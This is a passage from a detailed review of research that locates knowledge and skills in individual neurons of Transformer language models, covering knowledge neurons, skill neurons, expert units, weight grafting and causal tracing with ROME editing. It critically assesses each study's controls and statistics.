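This equals the drop in probability when the neuron is set to zero, apart from the error of using 20 steps. The method would then select neurons because zeroing them lowers the probability of the answer, and the test would check for that same effect. The test zeroes several neurons together and averages over many facts, so it isn't quite the same measurement, but a drop would be close to guaranteed.

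The reported running time suggests that Dai and colleagues did not calculate the scores one neuron at a time. With 36,864 neurons, 20 steps and nine phrasings, that would take about 6.6 million gradient calculations per fact. They reported an average of 13.3 seconds per fact, which would mean about 500,000 calculations per second, far too many for their hardware. If they scaled all the neurons in a layer together, the 12 layers would need only 12 × 20 × 9 = 2,160 calculations per fact, or about 160 per second.

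When all the neurons in a layer are scaled together, their scores add up to the effect of zeroing the whole layer at that position, and a single neuron's score may differ from the effect of zeroing that neuron alone. Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 1 and either one is enough to produce the answer, so P = min(1, a + b). Zeroing one of them changes nothing. If both rise together from zero, the answer reaches full probability when each is at 0.5, and each neuron gets a score of 0.5. Joint scaling can therefore find redundant neurons that testing one at a time would miss.

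Even so, the selection and the test overlap, because both concern the probability of the same answer, and Dai and colleagues do not describe setting aside any phrasings for the test. The fall of 29.03% is best understood as a check that the method finds influential neurons and a measure of their combined influence.

Doubling the activations adds little evidence beyond zeroing them, even though it goes beyond the range used to calculate the scores. In *Linear Effect of Neuron Activations in Transformer-based Language Models*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga changed neurons one at a time and found that the probability of an output word responds roughly linearly to a neuron's activation. If the response is linear, doubling a neuron's activation raises the probability by as much as zeroing it lowers it. The 31.17% rise and 29.03% fall are similar in size, which is consistent with this explanation.

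The replication found similar effects in a version of BERT-base that ignores capitalization, but zeroing neurons affected unrelated facts somewhat more than in the original results. According to the replication's documentation, this may be because some pairs counted as unrelated expressed the same fact.

### Sentences from the web

Dai and colleagues also tested whether the neurons respond to a fact in sentences that were not used to select the neurons. For each fact, they used Bing to collect up to ten texts containing both the subject and the answer, such as "Ireland" and "Dublin", and up to ten containing the subject, whether or not the answer also appeared. They blanked out the answer in the first group and a random word in the second, and added a third group of randomly chosen texts.

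| Text | Average activation, knowledge neurons | Average activation, baseline neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and answer | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Subject only | 0.019 | 2.312 |
| Random | −0.018 | 2.244 |

The knowledge neurons distinguished the first group from the other two far more clearly than the baseline neurons did. This is localisation by reading, and because the sentences were new, it avoids the circularity of the zeroing test.

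The comparison has a different weakness, because the groups also differ in the kind of word that is missing. In the Ireland example, the missing word is always a city in the first group but could be a verb or a preposition in the second. A neuron that responds whenever the missing word is a city would produce the same pattern. Testing the neurons on texts about the capitals of other countries, with the city blanked out, would show whether they respond to Dublin in particular.

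Some examples suggest that the neurons respond to more than the type of word. The two neurons for the capital of Ireland had an average activation of 5.77 for a sentence stating that Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland. The average was only 1.27 for a sentence calling Dublin the most iconic destination in Ireland, although the missing word was the same. The wording of the relation therefore matters, but the neurons might respond to any sentence about a capital. Dai and colleagues showed only the two highest and two lowest texts for each of three facts, so it is also unclear how often the neurons were active for the wrong relation.

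The reported activations may be the neurons' values before BERT's activation function is applied. The average for one text about a company in Kuwait was −0.59, but that function, GELU, cannot output anything below about −0.17.

### Rewriting a fact

To test localisation by editing, Dai and colleagues tried to replace the answer to a fact with another of the same type, such as a different city. They first dropped any knowledge neuron that appeared in at least 10% of the facts with the same relation. For each remaining neuron, they then changed the output vector:

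new vᵢ = vᵢ − t + 8t′

Here t is BERT's word vector for the old answer and t′ is the vector for the new answer. The output vector therefore contains a large multiple of the new word's vector, which should promote that word whenever the neuron is active.

Dai and colleagues made this edit for ten facts in each relation, about 340 in total. BERT's answer changed in 48.5% of cases, and in 34.4% of cases it changed to the intended word. The same edit to the same number of random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the intended one. They reported little harm to the model's other predictions.

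The comparison with random neurons shows that the location of the edit matters. But many random neurons may be inactive in the sentence, so the baseline neurons, which are highly active, would have been a stricter control. If the edit worked equally well on them, the knowledge neurons would be only one of several places where an edit can make BERT predict a new word.

Even a perfect success rate would not show that these neurons stored the old fact, because such a strong push towards a new answer can outweigh support for the old one from elsewhere in BERT. None of the measures tested whether BERT also changed its answers to questions that depend on the fact, such as which country's parliament meets in Dublin. Later editing methods, including ROME, were tested more broadly.

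### Erasing a relation

In the second editing experiment, Dai and colleagues tried to remove whole relations that can involve personal information. For each of four relations, they found the 20 neurons that appeared most often among the knowledge neurons for its facts and set their output vectors to zero. They measured the result by perplexity, which rises as the model gives lower probability to the correct words. A perplexity of 28 corresponds to a typical probability of 1/28, or about 3.6%. The table converts their perplexities for the erased relation to probabilities in this way.

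| Erased relation | Typical probability before | Typical probability after | Rise in perplexity, erased relation | Rise in perplexity, other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 0.07% | 0.03% | 106.6% | 1.1% |
| Citizenship | 3.6% | 2.6% | 36.7% | 4.2% |
| Occupation | 0.04% | 0.02% | 128.2% | 4.3% |
| Work location | 1.7% | 0.7% | 141.2% | 10.1% |

The edit affected the chosen relation much more than the others, which is good evidence of specificity and supports the idea that some of these neurons serve a relation rather than a single fact. However, "erasing" overstates the result. The typical probability for citizenship fell by only about a quarter, and BERT had given the correct birthplaces and occupations very low probabilities before the edit. Dai and colleagues did not report the effect of removing 20 random neurons in this experiment.

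When the goal is to remove private information from a model, it matters more whether the information can still be recovered. A model can still rank the correct answer first after that answer's probability has fallen, and perplexity alone does not show how often this happened.

### What kind of knowledge

The facts in these experiments are encyclopaedic, although the work is often described as a study of commonsense knowledge. Each fact connects a particular person, place or product with an answer such as a city, company or profession. Commonsense knowledge, such as the fact that a glass may break if it falls, often has no single correct answer and can be expressed in many more ways. These experiments do not show that BERT handles commonsense knowledge with a few neurons, and researchers later studied that question separately.

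Dai and colleagues also acknowledged that they tested only single-word answers in fill-in-the-blank sentences. They did not study how knowledge neurons interact, or whether the model uses the same neurons when it reasons from a fact instead of stating it.

### Recall during reasoning

*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) addressed that last question in Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, three much larger models with seven or eight billion parameters each. The researchers wrote 4,550 questions that each combine two facts. One question is who chairs the company that makes the Holden Caprice, a car. To answer step by step, a model has to recall that General Motors makes the car and then who chairs General Motors.

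The researchers found the knowledge neurons for each fact by asking the model about it directly, in more than five phrasings. They used the average activation of these neurons, called the KN Score, to measure how strongly the model recalls the fact. When the models directly answered questions that combined two facts, the scores were 8% to 13% lower than when each fact was asked about separately. When the models were first given worked examples and wrote out their reasoning, the scores for both facts were higher than for the separate questions, slightly or clearly so depending on the model.

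The gauge is reliable only if a model recalls a fact through the same neurons in every context. If the model uses different neurons when it reasons, the score will fall even though recall has succeeded. The score also leaves out part of what these models compute. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) explain in *MemoryLLM* that feed-forward layers in modern models such as LLaMA multiply two values for each neuron, one of which acts as a gate. The KN Score includes only the gate, so a neuron can score highly even when the other value is near zero and the neuron contributes almost nothing.

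In the 2024 study, the researchers also amplified the neurons for both facts in questions the model had answered incorrectly, and zeroed them in questions it had answered correctly. They repeated both tests with random neurons.

| Model | Wrong answers corrected, knowledge neurons | Wrong answers corrected, random neurons | Right answers lost, knowledge neurons | Right answers lost, random neurons |
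|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 31% | 3% | 77% | 9% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 35% | 18% | 64% | 26% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 38% | 1% | 92% | 4% |

These effects are large, and in two of the models changing random neurons had very little effect. In LLaMA2-7B, amplifying random neurons corrected half as many answers as amplifying the knowledge neurons, so part of the effect there is not specific to the facts.

The experiment does not quite establish the researchers' conclusion that failures to recall a fact cause more than a third of reasoning errors. The answer to the second fact is also the answer to the whole question, and the method chose that fact's neurons because they raise the probability of this answer. Amplifying them may therefore push the model towards the correct name whether or not it had failed to recall the fact. Amplifying only the first fact's neurons avoids this problem, since they promote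 "General Motors" and not the name of its chairperson. This corrected 18% to 21% of wrong answers. That is well above the random control in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, even though the control changed as many neurons as the two facts have together, but hardly above it in LLaMA2-7B.

### Memories without context

Jaiswal and colleagues object that the evidence for the key-value view comes from models no larger than GPT-2 and depends on people finding patterns by hand. They also point out that a feed-forward layer's input mixes information from many words, so it is hard to say what a key matches. They therefore trained models with up to a billion parameters in which every feed-forward layer receives only the current token's vector, without context.

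In these models, tokens of a similar kind, such as personal names, places or punctuation marks, activated similar sets of neurons. The feed-forward layers also mattered more for tasks that require retrieving information than for tasks that require logical reasoning. Giving these layers tokens without context makes their memory easier to inspect but also changes what it can hold. A layer that receives only the token "Ireland" has no information about whether the sentence concerns the country's capital or its currency, so the attention blocks have to supply that context. The design also performed worse than a standard Transformer. To close the gap, Jaiswal and colleagues offered a second version in which some feed-forward parameters have access to context.

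### Speech and pictures

*Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2024) also applies the key-value view to models trained on recorded speech. It treats each activation as a measure of how well the input matches a key.

Sato and Takagi (2025), in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, looked for knowledge neurons in MiniGPT-4, which combines pictures and text by passing the output of an image network to a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They used image-editing software to replace an object in a photograph, such as a bear, with plausible background. They first selected neurons that were much more active for the original photograph than for the edited one. From these they kept the neurons that contributed strongly to the word "bear" in the model's caption, measuring contribution as a neuron's activation multiplied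 by its gradient.

Sato and Takagi tested the neurons by adding random noise to their activations and checking whether the object disappeared from the caption. Using 90 photographs, they compared their neurons with equally large sets chosen by two earlier methods, one based on gradients and the other on activations and weights. Noise in their own neurons suppressed the object most effectively. In one example, the model called a bear on a rock "a large, dark-haired man" but still described the rest of the scene. Noise in the gradient-based set also removed objects but did more damage to other captions, and in one case the model produced only a string of the letter R. Noise in the third set had little effect.

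The noise was very strong, with a standard deviation between 40 and 120. For comparison, the knowledge neurons of LLaMA2-7B had an average activation of about 2 in the 2024 study of reasoning. The experiment shows that extreme values in these neurons can disrupt a caption, which is weaker evidence than the same result from zeroing them would be. The "knowledge" here is also the ability to recognise and name an object, which is closer to what a concept neuron does than to recalling a fact such as the capital of Ireland.

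The apparent location of the knowledge also depended on the method, even in the same model and for the same objects. The neurons found by Sato and Takagi's method were mostly in the middle and later layers, those from the gradient method were concentrated in earlier layers, and those from the third method were almost all in the last layer.

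## Skill neurons and the ranking of neurons by prediction, 2022 onwards

Knowledge neurons concern single facts, such as the capital of Ireland. In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022), Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for neurons behind a more general ability, such as telling a favourable film review from an unfavourable one. They ranked the 36,864 FFN neurons in RoBERTa-base by how well each neuron's activation predicted the right answer to a task.

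### A neuron's vote on a prompt token

RoBERTa fills in missing words, so a researcher can use it to classify a review by adding a blank and checking whether the model fills it with "Positive" or "Negative". Prompt tuning puts trainable vectors, called soft prompt tokens, before the review and adjusts them until the right label word becomes likely. These vectors act like written instructions but don't correspond to words. Tuning doesn't change the input and output vectors that each neuron had after pre-training.

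Attention carries information about the review to the positions of the soft prompt tokens, and a neuron's activation there therefore differs from one review to the next. Wang and colleagues treated this activation as a vote. For a neuron N and a prompt token p, they first calculated the neuron's mean activation on p over the training examples. On each validation example, an activation above this baseline counted as a vote for "positive" and one below it as a vote for "negative". Acc(N, p) is the share of votes that were right, and the predictivity of the neuron on that token is

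Pred(N, p) = max(Acc(N, p), 1 − Acc(N, p))

A neuron that predicts correctly on only 15% of examples scores 0.85, because reversing its predictions would make 85% of them correct. A neuron that is less active for favourable reviews is just as informative as one that is more active for them. Wang and colleagues used 127 prompt tokens and kept each neuron's highest score across them. They tuned the prompts five times, with different starting values and data orders, and averaged the five scores.

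Some tasks have three possible answers. In MNLI, for example, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Wang and colleagues split such a task into two questions, "follows or contradicts?" and "neutral or not?", and ranked the neurons separately for each. To measure accuracy on the whole task, they trained a linear classifier on the activations of the top neuron from each ranking.

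### What luck alone would give

With so many neurons to choose from, the best one will look somewhat predictive even if none of them carries any information. Suppose there are 1,000 validation examples, half of them positive, and the activations are unrelated to the labels. Each neuron's accuracy then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of √(0.25 / 1,000), or about 0.016. Since accuracies far below 0.5 count as much as those far above it, the search has 2 × 36,864 = 73,728 chances of finding an extreme value. The most extreme of that many would typically lie about 4.2 standard deviations from the middle:

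0.5 + 4.2 × 0.016 ≈ 0.57

Taking the best of 127 tokens raises this level slightly, and averaging over five runs lowers it slightly. Using more validation examples also lowers it. Wang and colleagues had 13,470 for SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, which brings the level down to about 0.52.

### One neuron and the whole model

The best neurons were far above that level. The table compares them with the full model after prompt tuning, in percent correct.

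| Task | Decision | Prompt tuning | Top neuron (two for Tweet and MNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentence from a film review: favourable or not | 91.8 | 91.6 |
| IMDB | Whole film review: favourable or not | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| Tweet | Positive, negative or neutral | 70.0 | 56.0 |
| MNLI | Follows, contradicts or neither | 76.8 | 74.7 |
| QNLI | Does the passage contain the answer? | 85.7 | 86.0 |
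| AG News | Business or sport | 98.8 | 98.9 |
| DBpedia | Company or athlete | 99.7 | 99.8 |

A single neuron did about as well as the whole model on each of the five two-way tasks. Two of these tasks were easier than the full versions, because Wang and colleagues used only two of the four topics in AG News and two of the 14 in DBpedia.

The only large gap between prompt tuning and the two top neurons is on tweets. Neurons in an untrained copy of the network scored exactly 48.3% there in every run, probably because the classifier always gave the most common label. Prompt tuning scored 21.7 points above that level and the two top neurons scored 7.7 points above it, about a third as much.

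How accurately a single neuron predicts sentiment depends heavily on where the researcher reads its activation. When Wang and colleagues used each neuron's average or maximum activation on the words of the review, they found hardly any highly predictive neurons. The 2017 sentiment unit, by contrast, was highly predictive in a model trained without sentiment labels. A soft prompt is trained on labelled reviews to elicit the answer. The neuron may help compute that answer or merely reflect a result computed elsewhere in the model, and its predictivity would be the same in both cases.

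### Adding noise

To test whether the model uses these neurons, Wang and colleagues added random noise (standard deviation 0.1) to the neurons' activations. They disturbed more and more neurons, either from most to least predictive or in random order. On all seven tasks, accuracy fell much further when they started with the most predictive neurons.

Noise has an advantage over zeroing as a test because it also disturbs random neurons that happen to be inactive. But noise of size ε in neuron i adds εvᵢ to the hidden state, where vᵢ is the neuron's output vector. Noise therefore does more damage in neurons with long output vectors, whatever their role, and comparing them with random neurons doesn't control for this.

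A more demanding control uses neurons that the same procedure picked for a different task. On tweets, adding noise to the top neurons for the two film-review tasks reduced performance much more than adding noise to the top neurons for other kinds of task. Neuron rankings were also more alike for similar tasks, especially in the upper layers. The neurons therefore seem related to sentiment, or something close to it, and not only to one dataset.

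Wang and colleagues also argued that skill neurons don't simply respond to particular words. When they replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with random label words, the ranking of the neurons hardly changed (average rank correlation 0.87), so the neurons aren't just preparing the model to output a certain word. Their other argument is weaker. They judged that the words most and least associated with the top SST-2 neuron conveyed no sentiment, but the least associated include "sham", "bogus", "repression" and "abusers", which are all negative.

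These results seem to conflict with Morcos and colleagues' finding that selective units matter no more than others. Wang and colleagues traced part of the conflict to how selectivity is measured. When they ranked RoBERTa's neurons by Morcos and colleagues' index, adding noise to the top-ranked ones hurt performance no more than adding it to random ones.

### Pre-training or prompt tuning?

Prompt tuning doesn't change the neurons' weights, so the weights must come from pre-training. But the neurons might predict the answer only because of the tuned prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the search with untuned prompts, either random vectors or instructions written by people. The table gives the accuracy of the best neurons in each case.

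| Task | Guessing | Untrained network | Random prompt | Written prompt | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.0 | 52.8 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 91.6 |
| IMDB | 50.0 | 58.0 | 76.7 | 75.1 | 92.0 |
| Tweet | 33.3 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 48.6 | 56.0 |
| MNLI | 33.3 | 32.2 | 39.8 | 40.5 | 74.7 |
| QNLI | 50.0 | 54.3 | 69.5 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| AG News | 50.0 | 62.7 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 98.9 |
| DBpedia | 50.0 | 60.9 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.8 |

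They concluded that skill neurons most likely arise in pre-training. The figures support this well for topics, where a random prompt is nearly as good as a tuned one, and fairly well for film reviews. For MNLI, however, the neurons found with a random prompt beat guessing by only 6.5 points, compared with 41.4 points for a tuned prompt. On tweets, the pre-trained network does better than the untrained one only after prompt tuning.

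Wang and colleagues also tested models trained with two other light methods that leave the neurons' input and output vectors unchanged. Adapter tuning inserts small trainable layers into the network, and BitFit adjusts only the constant terms. These models never used the tuned prompts, but disturbing the neurons found by prompt tuning still reduced their accuracy more than disturbing other neurons did. So the three kinds of training rely on some of the same neurons, as one would expect if pre-training had already given those neurons a role in the task.

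### Keeping 2% of the neurons

Wang and colleagues also tested how well RoBERTa performs without most of its neurons. In the top nine of its 12 layers, they kept only the most predictive 2% of neurons, about 550 in all, and fixed the other 98% at their baseline activations. A neuron with a fixed activation always adds the same vector, so they could delete it and add that vector to the layer's constant term. The pruned model still had 66.6% of the original parameters, because the attention blocks, the word vectors and the bottom three layers remained, and it ran about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast.

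After new prompt tuning, the smaller model lost 6.8 points on MNLI, 4.7 on QNLI, 4.0 on IMDB and 2.5 on SST-2. On the other three tasks it stayed within one point of the full model or improved slightly, so a small share of the feed-forward neurons is enough for most of the performance. Wang and colleagues compared this model only with the full one, not with one that kept a random 2% of the neurons. The results therefore don't show how much the choice of neurons matters, because the new prompts and the intact attention blocks might make up for a poor choice.

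The same ranking also helped predict whether a prompt tuned for one task would work on another. An earlier method compared which neurons each task's prompt activated. Restricting that comparison to the top 20% of skill neurons for the target task raised its correlation with actual success from 0.53 to 0.71.

### Information a model holds but does not use

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, describe two general problems with ranking neurons by what they predict. They treat the 768 dimensions of the hidden state in a multilingual version of BERT as neurons, and use them to predict grammatical properties such as tense and gender in nine languages.

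When researchers use the same probe to rank neurons and to test the ranking, as Dalvi and colleagues did, a high score may reflect a good probe rather than a good ranking. Antverg and Belinkov tested a linear probe and a Gaussian probe, which assumes that each neuron's values follow a bell curve, with each other's rankings. In some cases the Gaussian probe did better with randomly ordered neurons than the linear probe did with its own top neurons, and in other cases the reverse was true. The Gaussian probe was also better at memorising arbitrary labels. Predictivity largely avoids this problem because a single threshold on a single neuron has almost no capacity to memorise.

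The other problem is that a model may not use the information a probe finds. Antverg and Belinkov changed the top-ranked neurons and checked whether BERT's output changed in the right property alone, for example from "makes" to "made" and not to "prepared". Zeroing was ineffective. In most cases they could set about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero without affecting the output. They had more success when they shifted each neuron towards its usual value for the other property:

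new hᵢ = hᵢ + αᵢ(q′ᵢ − qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the neuron's average activation for words with the current property, such as masculine gender, and q′ᵢ is its average activation for words with the desired one. The factor αᵢ is 8 for the top-ranked neuron and smaller for lower-ranked ones. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 neurons produced the same word in a different gender 37% of the time, whereas zeroing those 50 never did.

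This intervention worked best with a third ranking, which uses no probe and orders neurons by the difference between q and q′, largest first. That ranking was usually the worst of the three for predicting the property. Antverg and Belinkov concluded that the neurons that hold information overlap with those the model uses, but are not the same. However, the third ranking succeeds partly because the shift is proportional to the difference between q and q′, so its top neurons move the hidden state furthest. A factor of 8 also pushes neurons well beyond their usual values.

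The noise test on skill neurons shows that the model uses them, which a prediction score alone would not show. It doesn't show that a high activation makes the model more likely to classify a review as favourable. A researcher could test this by changing a skill neuron's activation from its usual value for unfavourable reviews to its usual value for favourable ones and checking whether the model's answer changes.

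### Expert units

Before skill neurons, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, ranked units by how well they predict a concept, without tuning a prompt. Their concepts were 1,641 word meanings, each defined by 100 to 1,000 sentences that contain it and a similar number that don't. For each unit, they sorted the sentences by its highest activation in each and scored the order by average precision, which needs no activation threshold. At each sentence that contains the concept, they calculated the share of sentences up to and including that one that contain it, and then averaged these shares. A unit that ranks all the sentences with the concept first scores 1, and an unrelated unit scores roughly the proportion of sentences that contain the concept.

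Suau and colleagues counted outputs of the attention blocks as well as FFN neurons as units, for a total of 221,184 in RoBERTa-large. For concepts with at least one unit above 0.95, the median number of such "expert units" was seven. They concluded that very specific groups of units in the model are dedicated to different concepts.

But for 1,344 of the concepts, the test compares sentences containing a certain word with sentences that lack it, so a unit that responds to the word "football" would be a perfect expert in football. The other 297 concepts are harder because every sentence contains the same word and only its meaning differs. For example, "note" can mean a reminder or a musical sound. At a cut-off of 0.985, RoBERTa-large had an expert for only 15 of these 297 concepts. Most expert units could therefore be detecting words rather than meanings.

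Suau and colleagues also found that models with experts for more concepts did better on standard language tests (r² = 0.833). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because at most five models had results on those tests, and the researchers chose the cut-off for an expert that gave the highest correlation. They checked that the best cut-off was stable across different tests, but used the same models each time.

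They also intervened in GPT-2 Large, forcing the top 50 expert units for football to be active and giving the model the opening of their own abstract. The model continued with a passage about coaches and shooting skills. As with the sentiment unit, the sample shows only that these units can steer the text.

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, used the same scores to compare concepts in the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. They measured how much the expert neurons for each pair of words overlapped and compared this with people's ratings of how similar the words are. The correlation was 0.79 in the largest model, close to the 0.84 between human raters. Concepts also formed hierarchies. Of the experts shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", 42% were also experts for "animal", compared with 0.6% and 8% for the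 two baselines.

Agreement with human judgement was highest at the loosest cut-off, an average precision of 0.5, compared with about 0.29 for an unrelated neuron. Comparing the raw scores of all neurons, without any cut-off, worked about as well. The match with human judgement therefore comes from mostly weak associations across many neurons, which is closer to a distributed code than to a few dedicated expert neurons. Some of the overlap may also come from the test sentences, since a sentence about cats often mentions dogs.

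### Grafting a skill

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, object that a skill neuron's activation depends on the input and on many other weights, so finding the neuron doesn't identify the weights that produce the skill. To find those weights, they fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa-base on 13 tasks. Fine-tuning, unlike prompt tuning, can change weights throughout the model.

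They combined the two versions of the model in a "graft":

grafted weights = γ × fine-tuned weights + (1 − γ) × pre-trained weights

For each weight, γ is 1 if the graft takes the fine-tuned value and 0 if it keeps the original. Panigrahi and colleagues began with the weights that had changed most in fine-tuning and adjusted the selection by gradient descent to improve performance on the task. They stopped at 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500.

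The grafted model scored 92.4% on SST-2, against 92.3% for the fine-tuned model, and 84.7% on QNLI, against 88.0%. Panigrahi and colleagues report that grafts recover at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on every task. This holds for the larger of their two training sets, but with the smaller one three tasks reached only 93% to 94%. The measure is also generous because it includes accuracy that guessing would achieve. On QNLI, where guessing gives 50%, the graft recovered 91% of the fine-tuned model's advantage over guessing. Grafts of the same size did much worse when the weights were chosen at random or only by how much they had changed.

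Grafting is a form of localisation by editing. It locates the change that turns a general language model into a review classifier, but the classifier still relies on the other 99.99% of the weights to process the review. The few thousand grafted weights may also belong to many neurons, so a small graft doesn't imply a small set of skill neurons.

Whether a small graft exists depends on how the model was trained. Panigrahi and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent for the results above. When they fine-tuned with AdamW, a common alternative that scales each weight's updates separately, they found no small graft that performed well. Adding an L1 penalty on changes to the weights made small grafts possible again. Models can also learn the same task through different weights. BitFit, which trains only the constant terms, reached 87.8% on QNLI, but the constant terms from an ordinary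 fine-tuned model did not make a good graft.

### Helpful and harmful neurons in generative models

The method for finding skill neurons can't be applied directly to models that generate text from left to right. In these models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a neuron's activation on a prompt placed before the input text would be the same for every input. Recent studies of generative models mostly use attribution scores instead.

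In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked for both "good" neurons, which raise the probability of the right answer, and "bad" neurons, which lower it. They note that earlier searches, including one by Song and colleagues in 2024 for task-specific neurons, considered only neurons that help. A bad neuron differs from a skill neuron with reversed votes, which is less active when the answer is "positive" but may still help the model answer correctly.

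They studied Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Baichuan 2, with 7 billion. The four tasks, all posed as four-option multiple-choice questions, were naming the type of an entity, identifying phrases, judging sentiment and commonsense reasoning. They asked each question three times, with the options in a different order each time, to reduce the effect of lucky guesses. They then used integrated gradients, as Dai and colleagues had for facts, to score each neuron's effect on the probability of the right option relative to the wrong ones. Five example questions per task were enough to choose the neurons.

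Li and colleagues tried to lower performance by setting good neurons to zero and doubling the activations of bad ones, changing 100 neurons in total. They also tested 100 neurons that appeared in the lists for more than one task. The table shows the average fall in accuracy relative to its original value.

| Model | Neurons chosen for the task | Neurons common to several tasks | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
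| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 38.5% | none |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 54.2% | 53.0% | none |
| Llama 2 13B | 33.0% | 14.5% | 0.4% |

The contrast with random neurons is clear, but in Baichuan 2 the common neurons did almost as much damage as those chosen for each task. The common neurons may be involved in answering multiple-choice questions of any kind. In Llama 2 7B, accuracy on sentiment fell from 56% to about 19%, whereas a model that had only lost the ability to judge sentiment should still score about 25% by guessing among the four options. After Li and colleagues removed the common neurons from the lists, the remaining neurons mainly affected the task they were chosen for.

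The opposite intervention raised accuracy by 16.7% in Llama 2 7B, 22.8% in Baichuan 2 and 9.2% in Llama 2 13B, again relative to its original value. These figures and those in the table are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues tried 11 ratios of good to bad neurons for each task and reported the best result, using the same questions to choose the ratio and to measure the effect.

### Legal reasoning with control domains

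Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, tested whether neurons found for legal questions are specific to law. They used three legal tests, covering Chinese, American and Swiss law, and four controls, covering mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation. They scored the neurons of seven open-weight models by multiplying activation by gradient, and set the top 0.5% for each test to zero. These sets contained about 1,300 to 9,300 neurons, many more than Li and colleagues changed, and included dimensions of the attention blocks.

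Accuracy usually fell to nearly zero, whereas zeroing random neurons had no comparable effect. However, some comparisons are hard to interpret. The table gives four examples, in percent correct.

| Model and test | Intact model | Top neurons at zero | Random neurons at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, American law | 70.8 | 0.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, Swiss law | 14.2 | 1.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chinese law | 25.0 | 0.0 | 46.4 |
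| GPT-OSS-20B, physical common sense | 11.2 | 23.1 | 38.9 |

Damage to random neurons should not triple a model's score on a law exam, so the intact models may often have encoded the answer but failed to give it in the expected form. Even random guessing would get some questions right, so the near-zero scores suggest that zeroing the top neurons may have stopped the models from giving usable answers at all.

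The control tests help distinguish general from specific damage. In both Qwen models, zeroing the top neurons for one test also brought scores on nearly every other test close to zero, partly because the lists overlapped. In Llama 3.1 8B, 2,055 of the 5,570 top neurons appeared on all seven lists, although GPT-OSS-20B had no such neurons. When Onami and colleagues left out the neurons common to all seven lists and zeroed the rest, accuracy fell mainly on the test they had chosen the neurons for. This selective drop is much better evidence of specificity than the comparison with random neurons, because a model that still does well in medicine can still answer questions.

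Evidence for neurons that serve law in general is weaker. The three legal tests shared relatively many neurons in five of the models, even though they cover different countries and languages. In three models, zeroing the neurons for one legal test also tended to impair performance on the other two. But in Llama 3.1 and the two Gemma models, the legal neurons also overlapped substantially with those for medicine and physical common sense, so some of the overlap between the legal tests probably comes from demands they share with other difficult questions.

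## Tests of the claim that facts sit in a few neurons, 2023 onwards

Dai and colleagues found their knowledge neurons in BERT, and their edits produced the intended new answer in only about a third of cases. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had far more success with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. They traced facts to feed-forward layers in the middle of the network and rewrote them there. Dai and colleagues located facts in a few neurons, while Meng and colleagues located them in whole layers. Later critics have tested both claims, often in the same paper.

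### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues' method, causal tracing, measures which hidden states carry the information needed for an answer. It runs the model on the same prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers record every hidden state and the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the tokens of "Space Needle", so the model no longer has a clear subject and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
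3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one hidden state from the clean run, at one token position and one layer. The later layers then compute as usual.

Two differences summarise the result:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, the noise lowers the probability by 0.8, and restoring that one state raises it by 0.4, half of the drop.

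Averaged over 1,000 facts, the total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the hidden state at the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. States near the output at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model is about to give its answer there. Meng and colleagues then restored only the output of the feed-forward layers or only that of the attention blocks. At the last subject token, the feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points and attention 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network take in the subject and output what the model has memorised about it, and that attention later copies this to the end of the prompt.

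Causal tracing uses interventions to localise facts, but only coarsely. A feed-forward layer in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, and researchers usually restore five or ten neighbouring layers together. The method can therefore narrow the search to tens of thousands of neurons at one token position, but it doesn't single out a few of them.

### The ROME edit

To test whether these layers store facts, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one weight matrix in one layer. The matrix, W, turns the activations of a feed-forward layer into its output. Geva and colleagues had treated each neuron as a separate memory, whereas ROME treats the activations of the whole layer as a single key, k, and the output Wk as the value stored under it. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

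1. Find the key. The researchers place "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts and average the layer's activations at the last subject token. The result is k\*.
2. Find the value. They search by gradient descent for an output vector, v\*, that would make the model answer "Paris" if the layer produced it at that token. A penalty discourages changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the subject remains the same kind of thing.
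3. Write the pair into the matrix:

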